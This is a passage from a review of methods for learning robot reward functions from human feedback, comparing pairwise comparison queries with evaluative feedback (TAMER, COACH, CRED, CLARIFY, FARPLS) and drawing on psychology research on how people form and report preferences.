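In the simulations, the "about equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. It greatly helped volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer had the highest score. Information gain learned faster than volume removal with or without the option. The real participants never had the option, so this evidence comes only from simulated users. People might behave differently, because with δ = 1 the model predicts that someone who watches the same trajectory twice will say "about equal" only 46% of the time and pick a favourite the other 54%.

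People can also answer "about equal" for different reasons. One person may see that route B is longer and route A has a knock, and judge the two equally good. Another may miss a knock on one of two equally long routes. The model treats both answers as evidence that the rewards are close, so the robot learns from the second person that knocks hardly matter.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice between trajectories with a slider. People can use it to show how weakly or strongly they prefer one trajectory, but it can't help them see a difference they have missed.

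### Lining up the two behaviours

People may struggle to compare two behaviours that have few parts in common, even when one is clearly better. The system by Sadigh and colleagues makes the comparison easier by starting both trajectories in the same situation. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) builds on that system and also presents two alternatives for the robot in one environment.

Booth and colleagues assume that the two trajectories come from different policies, so they class the systems by Sadigh and Bıyık as contrast. But in the papers by Bıyık and colleagues, a trajectory is a starting state and a list of actions, so no policy needs to have produced it. The software searches for a good pair of trajectories directly, and in the user studies it searched 500,000 random pairs. A pair on the driving task can differ in speed, lane position, heading and distance to other cars at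 once, which makes it an even weaker contrast than the two routes for the can.

When clips start in different states, as in the study by Christiano and colleagues, a viewer has to separate how well the robot moved from how favourable its starting position was. According to the review, Ibarz and colleagues, who used the same method, found no benefit from choosing the clips the reward model was most uncertain about, and went back to picking clips at random. They did not establish whether people found the clips the model was uncertain about harder to judge.

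The trajectories in the system by Jain and colleagues were less well aligned in use than the figures in their 2015 paper suggest. The figures draw several trajectories over one another, but Booth and colleagues report that participants in the experiments watched the robot perform them one after another and then ranked them from memory. Jain and colleagues themselves named this as a limitation. The trajectories did share a start and end, which the review rightly counts as alignment.

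None of these studies showed people the same pair of behaviours both aligned and unaligned to see how their answers changed. The review's claim that unaligned clips are too hard to compare is plausible and follows from the theory, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Changing the situation as well as the behaviour

Sometimes the robot has no good question to ask in the current situation. Suppose it has to find out whether the person deducts 0 or 2 points for a knock, and the table allows only the usual two routes, which differ by one metre and one knock. The person would choose the clean route with probability 27% if the deduction is 0 and 73% if it is 2, so the answer would give only 0.16 bits of information. If the robot rearranged the table, keeping the same start and end points, so that the short route had two knocks and the clean one was two metres longer, the probabilities would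 be 12% and 88%, and the answer would give 0.47 bits.

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, automate this idea in simulation. Their method works in two loops:

1. The inner loop takes one environment. It samples reward functions from the robot's current belief, keeps a varied subset, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then scores every pair of these trajectories by information gain and returns the best pair.
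2. The outer loop changes the environment, for example by moving objects on a table or turning a grass path into gravel. It keeps track of how informative the inner loop's best pair was in each version and uses this to decide which version to try next.

The person therefore compares two behaviours, each of which would be right under a different reward function. Random movements can also yield high information gain, but they may not look like sensible attempts to do anything.

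Twenty-five people from a university campus tried the method on two tasks. In one, a robot carried coffee across a table with electronics on it. In the other, a delivery robot chose a route through a street network. People saw the trajectories as arrows drawn on a picture of the scene. They answered six questions per task with each of three methods, in random order. One alternative generated random runs in random environments and selected the most informative pairs. The other stayed in one environment and followed the robot's average estimate of the reward, with some random exploration. The table gives the medians:

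| | CRED | Random runs, random environments | Average estimate, one environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of learned and assigned reward, coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of learned and assigned reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except one: on the coffee task, the learned reward was not significantly better than with random runs.

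The two alternatives show why we should measure how easy questions are to answer separately from how much the robot learns from the answers. By the medians, people found random runs harder to judge than those from the method with one environment, but their answers about the random runs led to a better reward function on both tasks. The robot may learn little from easy questions that cover a narrow range of behaviour.

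In simulation, random runs were competitive with CRED on the delivery task, but with people they did clearly worse. Tung and colleagues point out that the random runs did not have to reach the goal, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret. A simulated user can compute the reward of a half-finished route as easily as the reward of a complete one. The result with people is the best evidence so far that a shared end point helps them, though it is indirect, because CRED differed from the random runs in other ways.

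The study measured how well people could convey preferences the researchers had given them. Participants had to avoid carrying coffee over electronics and avoid crossing asphalt, and the correct weights followed from those instructions. Some instructions were hard to follow exactly because they left out detail. The delivery task penalised grass at 2 points per unit of distance and asphalt at 5, but participants heard only that grass might be less energy efficient. Arrows on a picture also could not show hesitations or jerky movements, so the result applies more to preferences about where a robot goes than about how it moves.

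### Learning from the questions people skip

Information gain estimates a question's difficulty from a formula, but the robot could instead estimate it from which questions people have skipped. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to place each recorded segment at a point in an abstract space. Training pushes two segments apart if the person could choose between them, and pulls them together if the person skipped the pair. It also groups preferred segments with each other, and rejected segments with each other. For the next round, the program favours pairs at distances where people have mostly been able to answer. Among those, it picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most.

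Mu and colleagues tested this mainly with a simulated teacher, which skipped any pair whose partial returns were too close. A competing method, OPRL, selected pairs only by disagreement between reward models. The teacher could answer 13% to 32% of OPRL's questions, depending on the task, compared with 36% to 50% of those from a plain baseline and 47% to 76% of those from CLARIFY. Selecting pairs by disagreement alone seems to lead to questions that people can't answer, as volume removal does.

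The improvement in the learned policies was less consistent. On a task where a robot arm turns a dial, CLARIFY succeeded 78% of the time and OPRL 57%. On a task where the arm sweeps an object into a target area, the rates were 68% and 61%, even though the teacher could answer 69% of CLARIFY's questions and only 26% of OPRL's.

In a smaller test, human labellers compared clips of a simulated two-legged walker, with 100 labels per run and three runs per method:

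| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the labellers could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that agreed with the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the learned policy | 421 | 266 |

The labellers correctly answered about 55 of every 100 questions from CLARIFY and about 36 of every 100 from OPRL. But the labellers were Mu and colleagues themselves, who followed a written order of priorities, with stability first, then speed or smoothness, then posture. They knew the tasks well and had settled criteria, so their results may not carry over to people seeing the robot for the first time.

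*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) lets people explain why a question was hard, for example that two driving routes were too similar in safety. The program ranks possible questions by a conventional score, then goes down the list until a language model, given the person's earlier explanations, classifies one as answerable. If half of all possible questions are answerable and the language model classifies both kinds correctly 80% of the time, about 80% of the questions asked will be answerable when the list is long.

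That calculation assumes that a question's rank is unrelated to whether people can answer it, but the score that Mahmud and colleagues use makes this doubtful. The score averages the probability of the less likely answer over the candidate reward functions, so two identical trajectories score 0.5 and the 90/10 pair from the earlier table scores 0.1. Near-ties would therefore tend to fill the top of the list, and the filter would have to reject far more questions than the calculation assumes.

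### What an easy pair leaves out

A comparison is easiest to understand when the two options differ in only one property. If two routes are the same length but only one involves a knock, people can easily see what they are being asked to judge. However, their answer gives the robot little information about how much a knock matters.

Suppose the robot knows that the person dislikes knocks, but not whether a knock lowers a route's score by 2 points or 6. When the two routes are equally long, the person should choose the clean one 88% of the time if the penalty is 2 points and 99.8% of the time if it is 6, so their answer gives the robot only about 0.05 bits of information. If the clean route is four metres longer, those figures become 12% and 88%, and the answer gives 0.47 bits. To learn how the person weighs knocks against metres, the robot has to make them choose between avoiding a knock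 and taking a shorter route.

People probably find the second question harder than the first. When the routes are equally long, they only have to notice the knock and dislike it. When avoiding the knock adds four metres, they have to decide whether it is worth the extra distance, which they may never have considered. Under the preference model, the second question is no harder for someone who subtracts 2 points for a knock, because the rewards differ by 2 points in both cases.

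Choosing only the clearest pairs can lower the success rate. When Mu and colleagues replaced CLARIFY's selection rule with one that chose the pairs most likely to be clear, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. They suggest that the clearest pairs were not varied enough. The teacher was again simulated, and the pairs were clear because the two options in each had very different rewards. Those options may still have differed in more than one property.

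A robot could try to balance the two aims. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a cost, which the robot subtracts from the information gain. The robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. In one version, the cost falls as the gap widens between the options' largest and second-largest feature differences. A question about the two routes of equal length, which differ by one knock, would then have a lower cost than one about the original pair, which differ by one knock and one metre. The robot would ask about a trade-off only when the extra information outweighed the extra cost.

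They tested this cost only on simulated users, and found that the robot stopped asking questions close to the best time. Those users' answers depend only on the difference in total reward, so a pair that differs in one feature is no clearer to them than any other pair with the same difference in reward. The test therefore could not show whether people find single-feature pairs easier to compare, or whether easier answers make up for the information the robot gives up.

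## What changes when people watch one policy instead of comparing two behaviours?

A comparison query shows people two behaviours, so even a badly chosen pair gives them something to compare with. Someone giving evaluative feedback watches only one policy and has to compare it with what the robot did earlier, what they think it can do, or how they would do the task themselves.

| | Evaluative feedback | Comparison query |
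|---|---|---|
| What the person watches | One policy, often while it is still learning | Two recorded behaviours |
| What the answer refers to | The last action or two, or a whole run | Two whole segments |
| What the person compares it with | Whatever they have in mind | The other behaviour |
| What silence can mean | Approval, disapproval or a lapse of attention | The person skipped the question |
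| What the robot usually learns | A prediction of the feedback, or a policy directly | A reward function |

### Feedback as a number to predict

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treats feedback as a number that the program should learn to predict. It repeats four steps:

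1. The person watches and presses one key for approval or another for disapproval.
2. If the actions come too fast to judge one by one, the program spreads the feedback over the last fraction of a second. It leaves out the most recent 0.2 seconds, because nobody reacts that quickly.
3. It compares the feedback with its model's prediction for those actions and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
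4. In the new situation, it takes the action for which the model predicts the most approval.

If the person presses nothing, the model stays as it is, since they may have stopped paying attention.

TAMER plans only one action ahead. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive person has already considered the long-term effects before giving feedback. A program that maximises total praise over time can perform badly. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) simulated a trainer who gave a point for every correct step towards a goal. TAMER did well with this feedback, but Q-learning, a standard method that adds up future rewards, performed poorly because it tried to avoid ending the trial.

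Feedback on one policy at a time can mislead the model when people's standards change. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as the robot improves, though they had not tested this. Suppose that early in training a person praises an arm for going round a can, and the model learns to predict 3 points for the detour and 1.4 for driving straight through. Later the person takes the detour for granted and gives it only 1 point each time. If each update halves the error, the prediction for the detour falls from 3 to 2, then to 1.5, then to 1.25. That is below the 1.4 predicted for driving straight through, so the arm now drives into the can, even though the person praised the detour every time.

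MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward, because a single reward was less than the model had predicted.

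### Feedback as a judgement of the current policy

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around a different idea of what people mean by praise. In COACH, feedback estimates the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of taking this action now − value of what the current policy does on average

Both values count the rewards that follow as well as the immediate one. In the can example, the advantage of route A (worth −4) depends on what the arm usually does:

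| What the arm usually does | Value | Advantage of route A |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, two knocks | −6 | +2 |
| Route A | −4 | 0 |
| Route B | −3 | −1 |

The same person, with the same criteria, would praise, ignore or criticise route A depending on how well the robot had been doing. Animal trainers deliberately reward a poor attempt that improves on the last one, then withdraw the reward once the animal can do better.

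COACH does not build a model of the feedback. After each action it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the feedback, α sets the size of the step, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇π points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise raises the action's probability, criticism lowers it, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the extra feedback that actions receive when the robot takes them more often. Weak praise could undo a habit with TAMER, but it can't here, because any positive f makes the action more likely.

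In a simulated grid world, each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. TAMER was slightly ahead when the simulated trainer rewarded correct actions regardless of the policy. When the trainer gave feedback according to the advantage, COACH was best, and 29% of TAMER's training runs never reached the goal in 100 attempts. On the TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used the strategies COACH is designed for, so the TurtleBot result is weak evidence of how either method would do with ordinary people.

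Despite the "convergent" in its name, COACH can behave sub-optimally with three types of feedback, including advantage feedback, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. MacGlashan and colleagues had argued that the method reaches a local optimum if people's feedback matches the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three types.

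### A dog that was bad, alright or good

To test whether people judge an action against the current policy, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of all three behaviours. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took an unnecessarily long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

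After each step the dog took, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise). The dog made the trip three times. Its behaviour on the first two trips was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and on the third it was alright for every group. The behaviour was programmed in advance, so feedback didn't affect it. The researchers then compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the third trip, where the dog did the same thing in every group.

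| First two trips | Change on the third trip | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improvement | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | None | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Deterioration | −10.8 | −18 |

The group whose dog had improved differed from both other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. The article does not state how many people took part.

This is good evidence against the assumption that feedback depends only on the action, but weaker evidence that feedback follows the advantage. When the dog did what it had always done, the advantage of the step was zero, yet people scolded it. They may have been frustrated that the dog had ignored their two earlier comments on that step. Or they may have been comparing the dog with the good behaviour they were trying to teach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), a later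 extension of COACH, describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the policy the trainer wants. That would explain why people scolded the unchanged dog, but not why most of them praised the improved one, which was still taking the long way.

People also disagreed with each other. In the improving group, half of the responses were 24 or higher, but the mean was only 9.8, so some participants must have scolded a dog that most of the others praised.

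A program that fits numerical ratings would treat these responses as contradictory ratings of the same action. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because, in the standard preference model, a person's increased strictness cancels out if it affects both clips by the same amount. If the person also starts to care about something new, that change doesn't cancel out.

### More than one way to win

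The flexibility that makes ratings unstable may also make them useful. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) compared 26 people with a simulated teacher on the game Pac-Man. The people all judged the same recorded games, in which Pac-Man paused after each move so they could press "correct action" or "bad action". The simulated teacher had learned one policy that always won. It marked a move as correct if this policy would have made it and as bad otherwise, but gave no feedback in situations that had not come up while it was learning the policy.

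A reinforcement learning program then played 1,000 games with the help of each set of judgements, treating each judgement as 70% reliable. One "correct" therefore gave a move a 70% chance of being good, and two gave it 84%. The program combined these probabilities with what it had learned from its own games. The table shows its average score over the 1,000 games:

| Teacher | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
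| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

Human teachers raised the score by twice as much as the simulated teacher on board 2, and by more than three times as much on board 3. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the opposite. When they reviewed the simulated teacher's judgements, they found it had criticised moves that would have led to a win by a different route from its own. They suggest that people did better because they recognised several ways of winning, including ones they might not have chosen themselves.

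The published error margins are too narrow because their calculation treats each teacher's 30 learning runs as independent samples. But even if all the variation came from differences between the 26 teachers, the margins would be roughly ±6 and ±23 points, smaller than people's leads of 18 and 41 points. The explanation for these leads is less certain than the leads themselves, because people could also judge situations that the simulated teacher had never encountered, and the experiment does not separate the two advantages.

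The lead disappeared when people were told that silence meant "no mistake". They could stay silent while Pac-Man played reasonably well, and were to press "correct" only when sure that a move was the best one. That may have made them judge more like the simulated teacher. Without any instruction, people were silent about 30% of the time. The program did better when it counted silence as approval, even for people told that it meant the opposite. But the recorded play was better than random, so the program also did better when every move in the videos was labelled "good" than when every move was labelled "bad". The result therefore doesn't establish what people meant by silence.

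A person with a "correct" button can approve of two winning strategies on separate occasions. A comparison query that shows both makes them choose one, unless it offers an "about equal" answer. If they choose at random, the answers should even out over many queries. If they choose the strategy that looks more familiar, the robot learns a preference for familiarity that they would not have expressed by rating the two separately.

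### Judging one option or two

Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see several options together, from separate evaluation, in which they see each option alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed that moving from one to the other can reverse people's preferences. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with a budget of $10 to $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

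Students who saw both dictionaries were willing to pay more for the larger, torn one (p < 0.001). Students who saw only one offered an average of about $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. That difference was not significant on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two settings was (p < 0.001).

Hsee's explanation is that some properties are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. He tested this in a second study by asking 112 students to set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the required language, and the other had an average of 3.0 and 70 programs. Students who saw one candidate offered more to the one with better grades (p < 0.001). Those who saw both leaned towards the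 more experienced one (p = 0.1). When students who saw one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of each property on a four-point scale, they averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the number of programs.

The effect can even make people value a smaller set more than a larger one that contains it. In a later article, Hsee (1998) reports that when people saw only one set of dinnerware, they judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw the sets side by side, they preferred the larger one.

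In robotics, a knock is like the torn cover because it looks bad by itself, while the length of a route is like the number of entries, which is hard to judge alone. Suppose a person subtracts 1 point per metre and 2 per knock, and compares route A with a 5 m route that avoids the can. Route A scores −4 and the long route −5, so the standard model predicts that the person will choose route A 73% of the time. If they instead rate each route on its own, they can't tell whether 5 m is long for this robot, so they give distance only half its usual weight. The long route then scores higher than route A, at −2.5 compared with −3.

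The two formats would teach the robot different objectives. It would learn from the comparisons that a knock is as bad as 2 m of extra travel, but from the ratings that a knock is as bad as 4 m. A robot trained on the ratings would take detours that the same person would reject if they saw the alternative.

The half weight is invented, and Hsee's participants judged dictionaries and job candidates, not robots. Each student in his separate evaluation also judged only one option, which doesn't happen in robot training. A person who rates fifty runs learns from them what a normal route looks like. The theory therefore predicts that distance will count for little in the first few ratings and for more later. If so, someone who rated the same run at the start and end of a session could give it two different scores without having changed their mind about what matters.

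Comparisons also introduce a bias. The psychologists Markman and Medin argued that people choosing between options give extra weight to alignable differences, which are differences in a property that both options have. The difference between a 2 m route and a 3 m route is alignable because both routes have a length. If the arm stops on only one route to let a person reach across the table, that event has no counterpart on the other, so someone comparing the routes may give it less weight than someone who watches that run alone. Both theories predict that people comparing two runs will give more weight to properties that the runs share in different amounts, such as length and duration. People rating a single run should give more weight to events that are good or bad in themselves.

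Neither theory establishes which objective is right. Sunstein (2018) notes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the reversals leave open whether either way of judging is reliable. Comparisons bring out properties that are hard to judge alone, which is a good reason to use them if those properties matter. But someone who lives with a robot sees it take one route at a time. If they would never notice an extra metre in use, a robot that knocks over cans to save that metre has correctly learned how they compare routes, but this doesn't help them in their kitchen.

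### What a single run hides

One run shows what a policy does in only a few situations. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for COACH. A trainer would need to read the robot's policy directly to give feedback that exactly matches the advantage, but in practice they can only estimate the policy from what they have watched.

Suppose a policy succeeds from nine starting positions out of ten and always fails from the tenth. A person who watches five runs from random starts has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no failure. They would need to watch 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Five successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since a policy that fails 45% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time.

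If fifty people each watched five random runs, about thirty would see no failures and twenty would see at least one. Their ratings would disagree, and an algorithm might treat the disagreement as random error even though each person had accurately rated what they saw. If every run began at the same table, watching more runs would not help. There would be a 90% chance that the table was a good start, and then nobody would ever see the robot fail.

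Showing a second policy alongside the first does not solve this problem. Suppose the second policy never fails, and a person watches five pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair share a random start. The probability that no pair uses the bad start is still 59%, and in that case the two policies look equally reliable. One pair from the bad start would be enough to tell them apart, so the choice of starts matters more here than the format of the answer. This is why methods for summarising a policy select the situations they show.

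Booth and colleagues raise the related objection that people asked for feedback on single runs may not yet have seen the important aspects of the robot's behaviour vary. Every comparison shows people at least some variation. Someone who watches one policy sees variation only if the situation or the policy changes, and during training the policy usually changes too slowly for them to compare the old behaviour with the new.

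### The two formats on the same robot tasks

Researchers could test Hsee's theory directly on robots by collecting both ratings and comparisons of the same behaviour. *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance* (Zhang, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) partly does this. It develops one algorithm for evaluative feedback and another for comparisons, and applies both to the same five tasks. Two of the tasks used a real robot arm, which had to move its gripper to a marked area or drop a ball through a hoop.

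Their results for evaluative feedback mostly concern how much feedback people have to give. Their system groups situations by simple facts, such as whether the gripper is holding the ball. It asks for feedback in the groups where it has predicted people's feedback poorly or has had little so far, whereas a simpler system asks at random moments. Six people trained the real robot on each task. For reaching, the selective method did about as well as a system that asked at half of all steps, with feedback on only 13.8% of them. For placing the ball, it needed feedback on 17% of steps and did much better than the alternatives.

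People also reported a better experience and less mental effort with the selective method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for feedback tired people and led to mistakes, which may be why asking at half of all steps worked so poorly on the harder task. They did not ask real people at every step because it would have taken too long.

Comparing these two algorithms directly would not isolate the effect of the feedback format, because they also differ in which behaviours people see and how the feedback is used. People evaluate actions while the robot is learning, but they compare segments cut from random trajectories. Evaluative feedback helps the robot learn faster when the task already provides a reward, whereas people's comparisons determine the reward function.

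In the same study, Zhang and colleagues programmed the simulated trainers to require better actions as training went on. This assumption agrees with Knox and Stone's suspicion about rising standards, but because it was built into the simulation, the simulated feedback cannot confirm that people behave this way.

One clear practical argument for showing a single run is that it takes less time to watch. Bıyık reports that his group's method for learning from spoken or written comments on one trajectory was almost twice as fast, in elapsed time, as learning from pairwise comparisons. But the gain cannot be credited to the single trajectory alone, because a comment such as "cut the slices larger" also identifies the criterion, which a rating does not.

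An experiment could isolate the effect of the format by having the same people judge the same recorded runs in both formats. Cederborg and colleagues tested two sets of instructions by showing each person the same games twice, mirrored the second time so that the videos did not look the same. A robotics experiment could adapt this design by asking people to rate a set of runs and later compare mirrored copies in pairs, with half of the group starting with the comparisons. The researchers could then train a policy on each set of answers and have people judge both policies from starting states that appeared in neither the original nor the mirrored runs.

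### Do people know it when they see it?

Both formats assume that people can recognise good behaviour even if they can't produce it. Knox and Stone say that a person should be able to train a program on a task of any difficulty, as long as they can judge the overall quality of its behaviour. Whether they can judge this depends on the task.

Tetris shows both the strength and a limit of training a policy while watching it. Nine people trained programs with TAMER, and by the third game the programs were clearing about 66 lines on average. The fastest of the other methods that Knox and Stone list was clearing about 5 at that point. Trainers could easily see a misplaced piece and had enough time to judge each move. But most of them stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could train the program to play any better. Other methods available at the time went on to clear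 hundreds of thousands of lines after several thousand games. TAMER's simple model may have limited the program, but the trainers' remarks suggest that they had also run out of useful feedback to give.

Good behaviour is harder to recognise when it looks wrong. In Mountain Car, another of the tasks, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A person who doesn't understand this could easily punish the car for moving away from its goal. Nineteen people trained programs on the task. The five best trainers' programs consistently beat two versions of a standard learning program, while the five worst trainers' programs did somewhat worse than one of them. Four trainers had no background in computer science, and their programs did at least as well as the others, so the skill was probably not technical.

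The published figures also leave out people's first attempts, because Knox and Stone treated the first two training runs in Tetris and the first in Mountain Car as practice. That is reasonable in a test of the algorithm, but the results therefore describe people who had already watched the program learn at least once, and don't show how much worse the feedback was while people were still working out how the program responded.

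People cannot see some qualities of a robot's behaviour in the time they have to answer. Knox and Stone list this as an open problem for tasks where part of the behaviour is hidden or its results come late. A robot may tighten a screw that works loose a week later, or stack plates in a way that makes the next person's job harder. Comparing two clips doesn't help if both end before the screw comes loose.

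## What happens when people settle their criteria while answering?

People may also start judging before they know which qualities matter to them. Someone who has never watched a robot arm move cans has had no reason to consider how bad it is to knock one, and may not decide until halfway through a session. The standard preference model treats their early and late answers as noisy reports of the same reward function. Psychologists have long disputed whether people have such stable preferences.

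### Reported or constructed

In one view, people's values exist much as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can. The standard preference model takes this view and also assumes that the errors are random. In the other view, people often construct a preference when asked for it, so the question helps to determine the answer. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the research behind the second view. Most of it concerns preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce different rankings of the same options.

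In one experiment, people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. The safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, but about 88% put the higher price on the long shot. The figure was 87% among those who had chosen the safe bet, so a person's choice was almost no help in predicting which bet they would price higher.

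Random error doesn't produce such a lopsided result, but people with stable values could produce it if they reported those values in a biased way. Slovic describes a later study that traced nearly two-thirds of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot. Being asked for a price in dollars seems to draw people's attention to the size of the dollar prize. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

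Choices have a bias of their own, so we can't assume that they reveal true values and that only prices distort them. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Judging by their figures, only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

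These experiments changed the form of the question, whereas a person labelling robot clips answers the same kind of question every time. The reversals therefore don't establish that the person's criteria will shift during a session. But Slovic applies the constructive view to complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, and for most people robot behaviour is both complex and unfamiliar. Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who label robot clips get the repetition, but usually not the feedback or the penalties.

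### Changing criteria over 36 comparisons

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked twelve people, most of whom knew little about robotics, to compare videos of a simulated arm picking up one of six cans and putting it in a bin. Each person judged 36 pairs in about 15 minutes, then watched a recording of their screen and recalled what they had been thinking.

Eight of them knew too little about the robot to form criteria that would cover later situations. One participant first thought the robot must not knock the can down, because it probably couldn't pick the can up again. He changed the priority he gave collisions after seeing the robot push a can over and still grasp it. Many participants were unsure how much weight to give efficiency because they didn't know how long a path normally was. They could see which of two paths was longer, but not whether the difference was large for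 this robot. One participant missed a minor collision between the can and the table.

The participant who changed his mind about knocks may have always wanted the can to end up in the bin, and changed only his conceptual model of the robot. Everything in this study is consistent with people having stable values and learning which behaviours serve them. Whether a person's values change or only their understanding of the robot, an algorithm that fits one fixed penalty for knocks goes wrong, because it uses the early answers as evidence for a penalty that the person adopted later.

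This was a small interview study, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to put their reasoning into words. The study is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they do.

### What FARPLS adds to the two videos

FARPLS is a labelling program that Lyu and colleagues built to help with these problems. Since the arm is simulated, the program can calculate eleven features of each trajectory, such as collisions, path length and power use. It sorts the features under safety, efficiency and task quality, measures how far apart every two trajectories are on each of these criteria, and groups the ones that are most alike. The person gets several kinds of help:

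- The first pairs come from groups the person has not seen yet, and the program favours pairs with very different features.
- Buttons mark key moments, such as a collision, the can's highest point or its release. They show a still picture of the moment and replay that part of the video.
- A chart shows where a trajectory falls in the range of all the trajectories, for the feature on which it is most unusual.
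- After every ten pairs or so, the program repeats an old one. It praises the person for giving the same answer, and otherwise suggests a break.

Variation Theory implies a different order. Two trajectories from different groups usually differ in many features at once, which is closer to what the theory calls fusion than to what it calls contrast. Users still rated the order they saw 6.2 out of 7 for helping them get to know the situations and establish criteria, though they had no other order to compare it with.

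### The experiment with 42 people

Another 42 people used either FARPLS or a plain version with two videos and a progress bar, 21 in each group. Each judged 105 distinct pairs and ten repeats. The ratings in the table are on a seven-point scale.

| Mean for each group | Plain version | FARPLS | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of repeated pairs that got the same answer | 0.79 | 0.89 | Yes |
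| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | Yes |
| "I can easily establish comparison criteria" | 4.67 | 5.62 | Yes |
| My criteria cover new situations in later videos | 3.86 | 5.05 | Yes |
| Confidence in the answers | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| Mental effort | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| I may overlook important details | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |

FARPLS users were more consistent than users of the plain version and found it easier to establish criteria, but they took 39% longer. They felt just as likely to have overlooked something, though self-ratings probably can't detect oversights, because a person who missed a knock doesn't know it happened. Lyu and colleagues went through the features with the 21 users of the plain version and found that 18 had ignored power use and 14 had ignored contact force, neither of which can be seen in a video. Six had ignored path length, and nobody had ignored collisions.

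Lyu and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, since users of the plain version were clearly less consistent but not significantly less confident. The evidence for this is weak, with 21 people in a group. Users of the plain version were half a point less confident on average, and a larger study might have found a significant difference.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. A person who never notices knocks can answer every repeat the same way and teach the robot to ignore knocks. The measure may also have favoured FARPLS, because only its users received messages about their consistency. Both programs drew the repeats at random from the pairs labelled so far, so roughly a third would have come from the first fifteen pairs. In FARPLS, the early pairs showed very different trajectories, which probably made them easier to answer the same way twice.

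Lyu and colleagues tested all the aids together, so we can't tell which of them helped. They had too few labels to train a reward model or policy, so the study can't show that a robot would have learned a better objective.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) isolates the effect of one aid, an explanation that names the feature the robot has too little information about. Some participants read it before ten comparison queries. But participants first see three trajectories that follow the objective they are supposed to convey, so the design can test how well people express an objective they were given, but not how they form their own.

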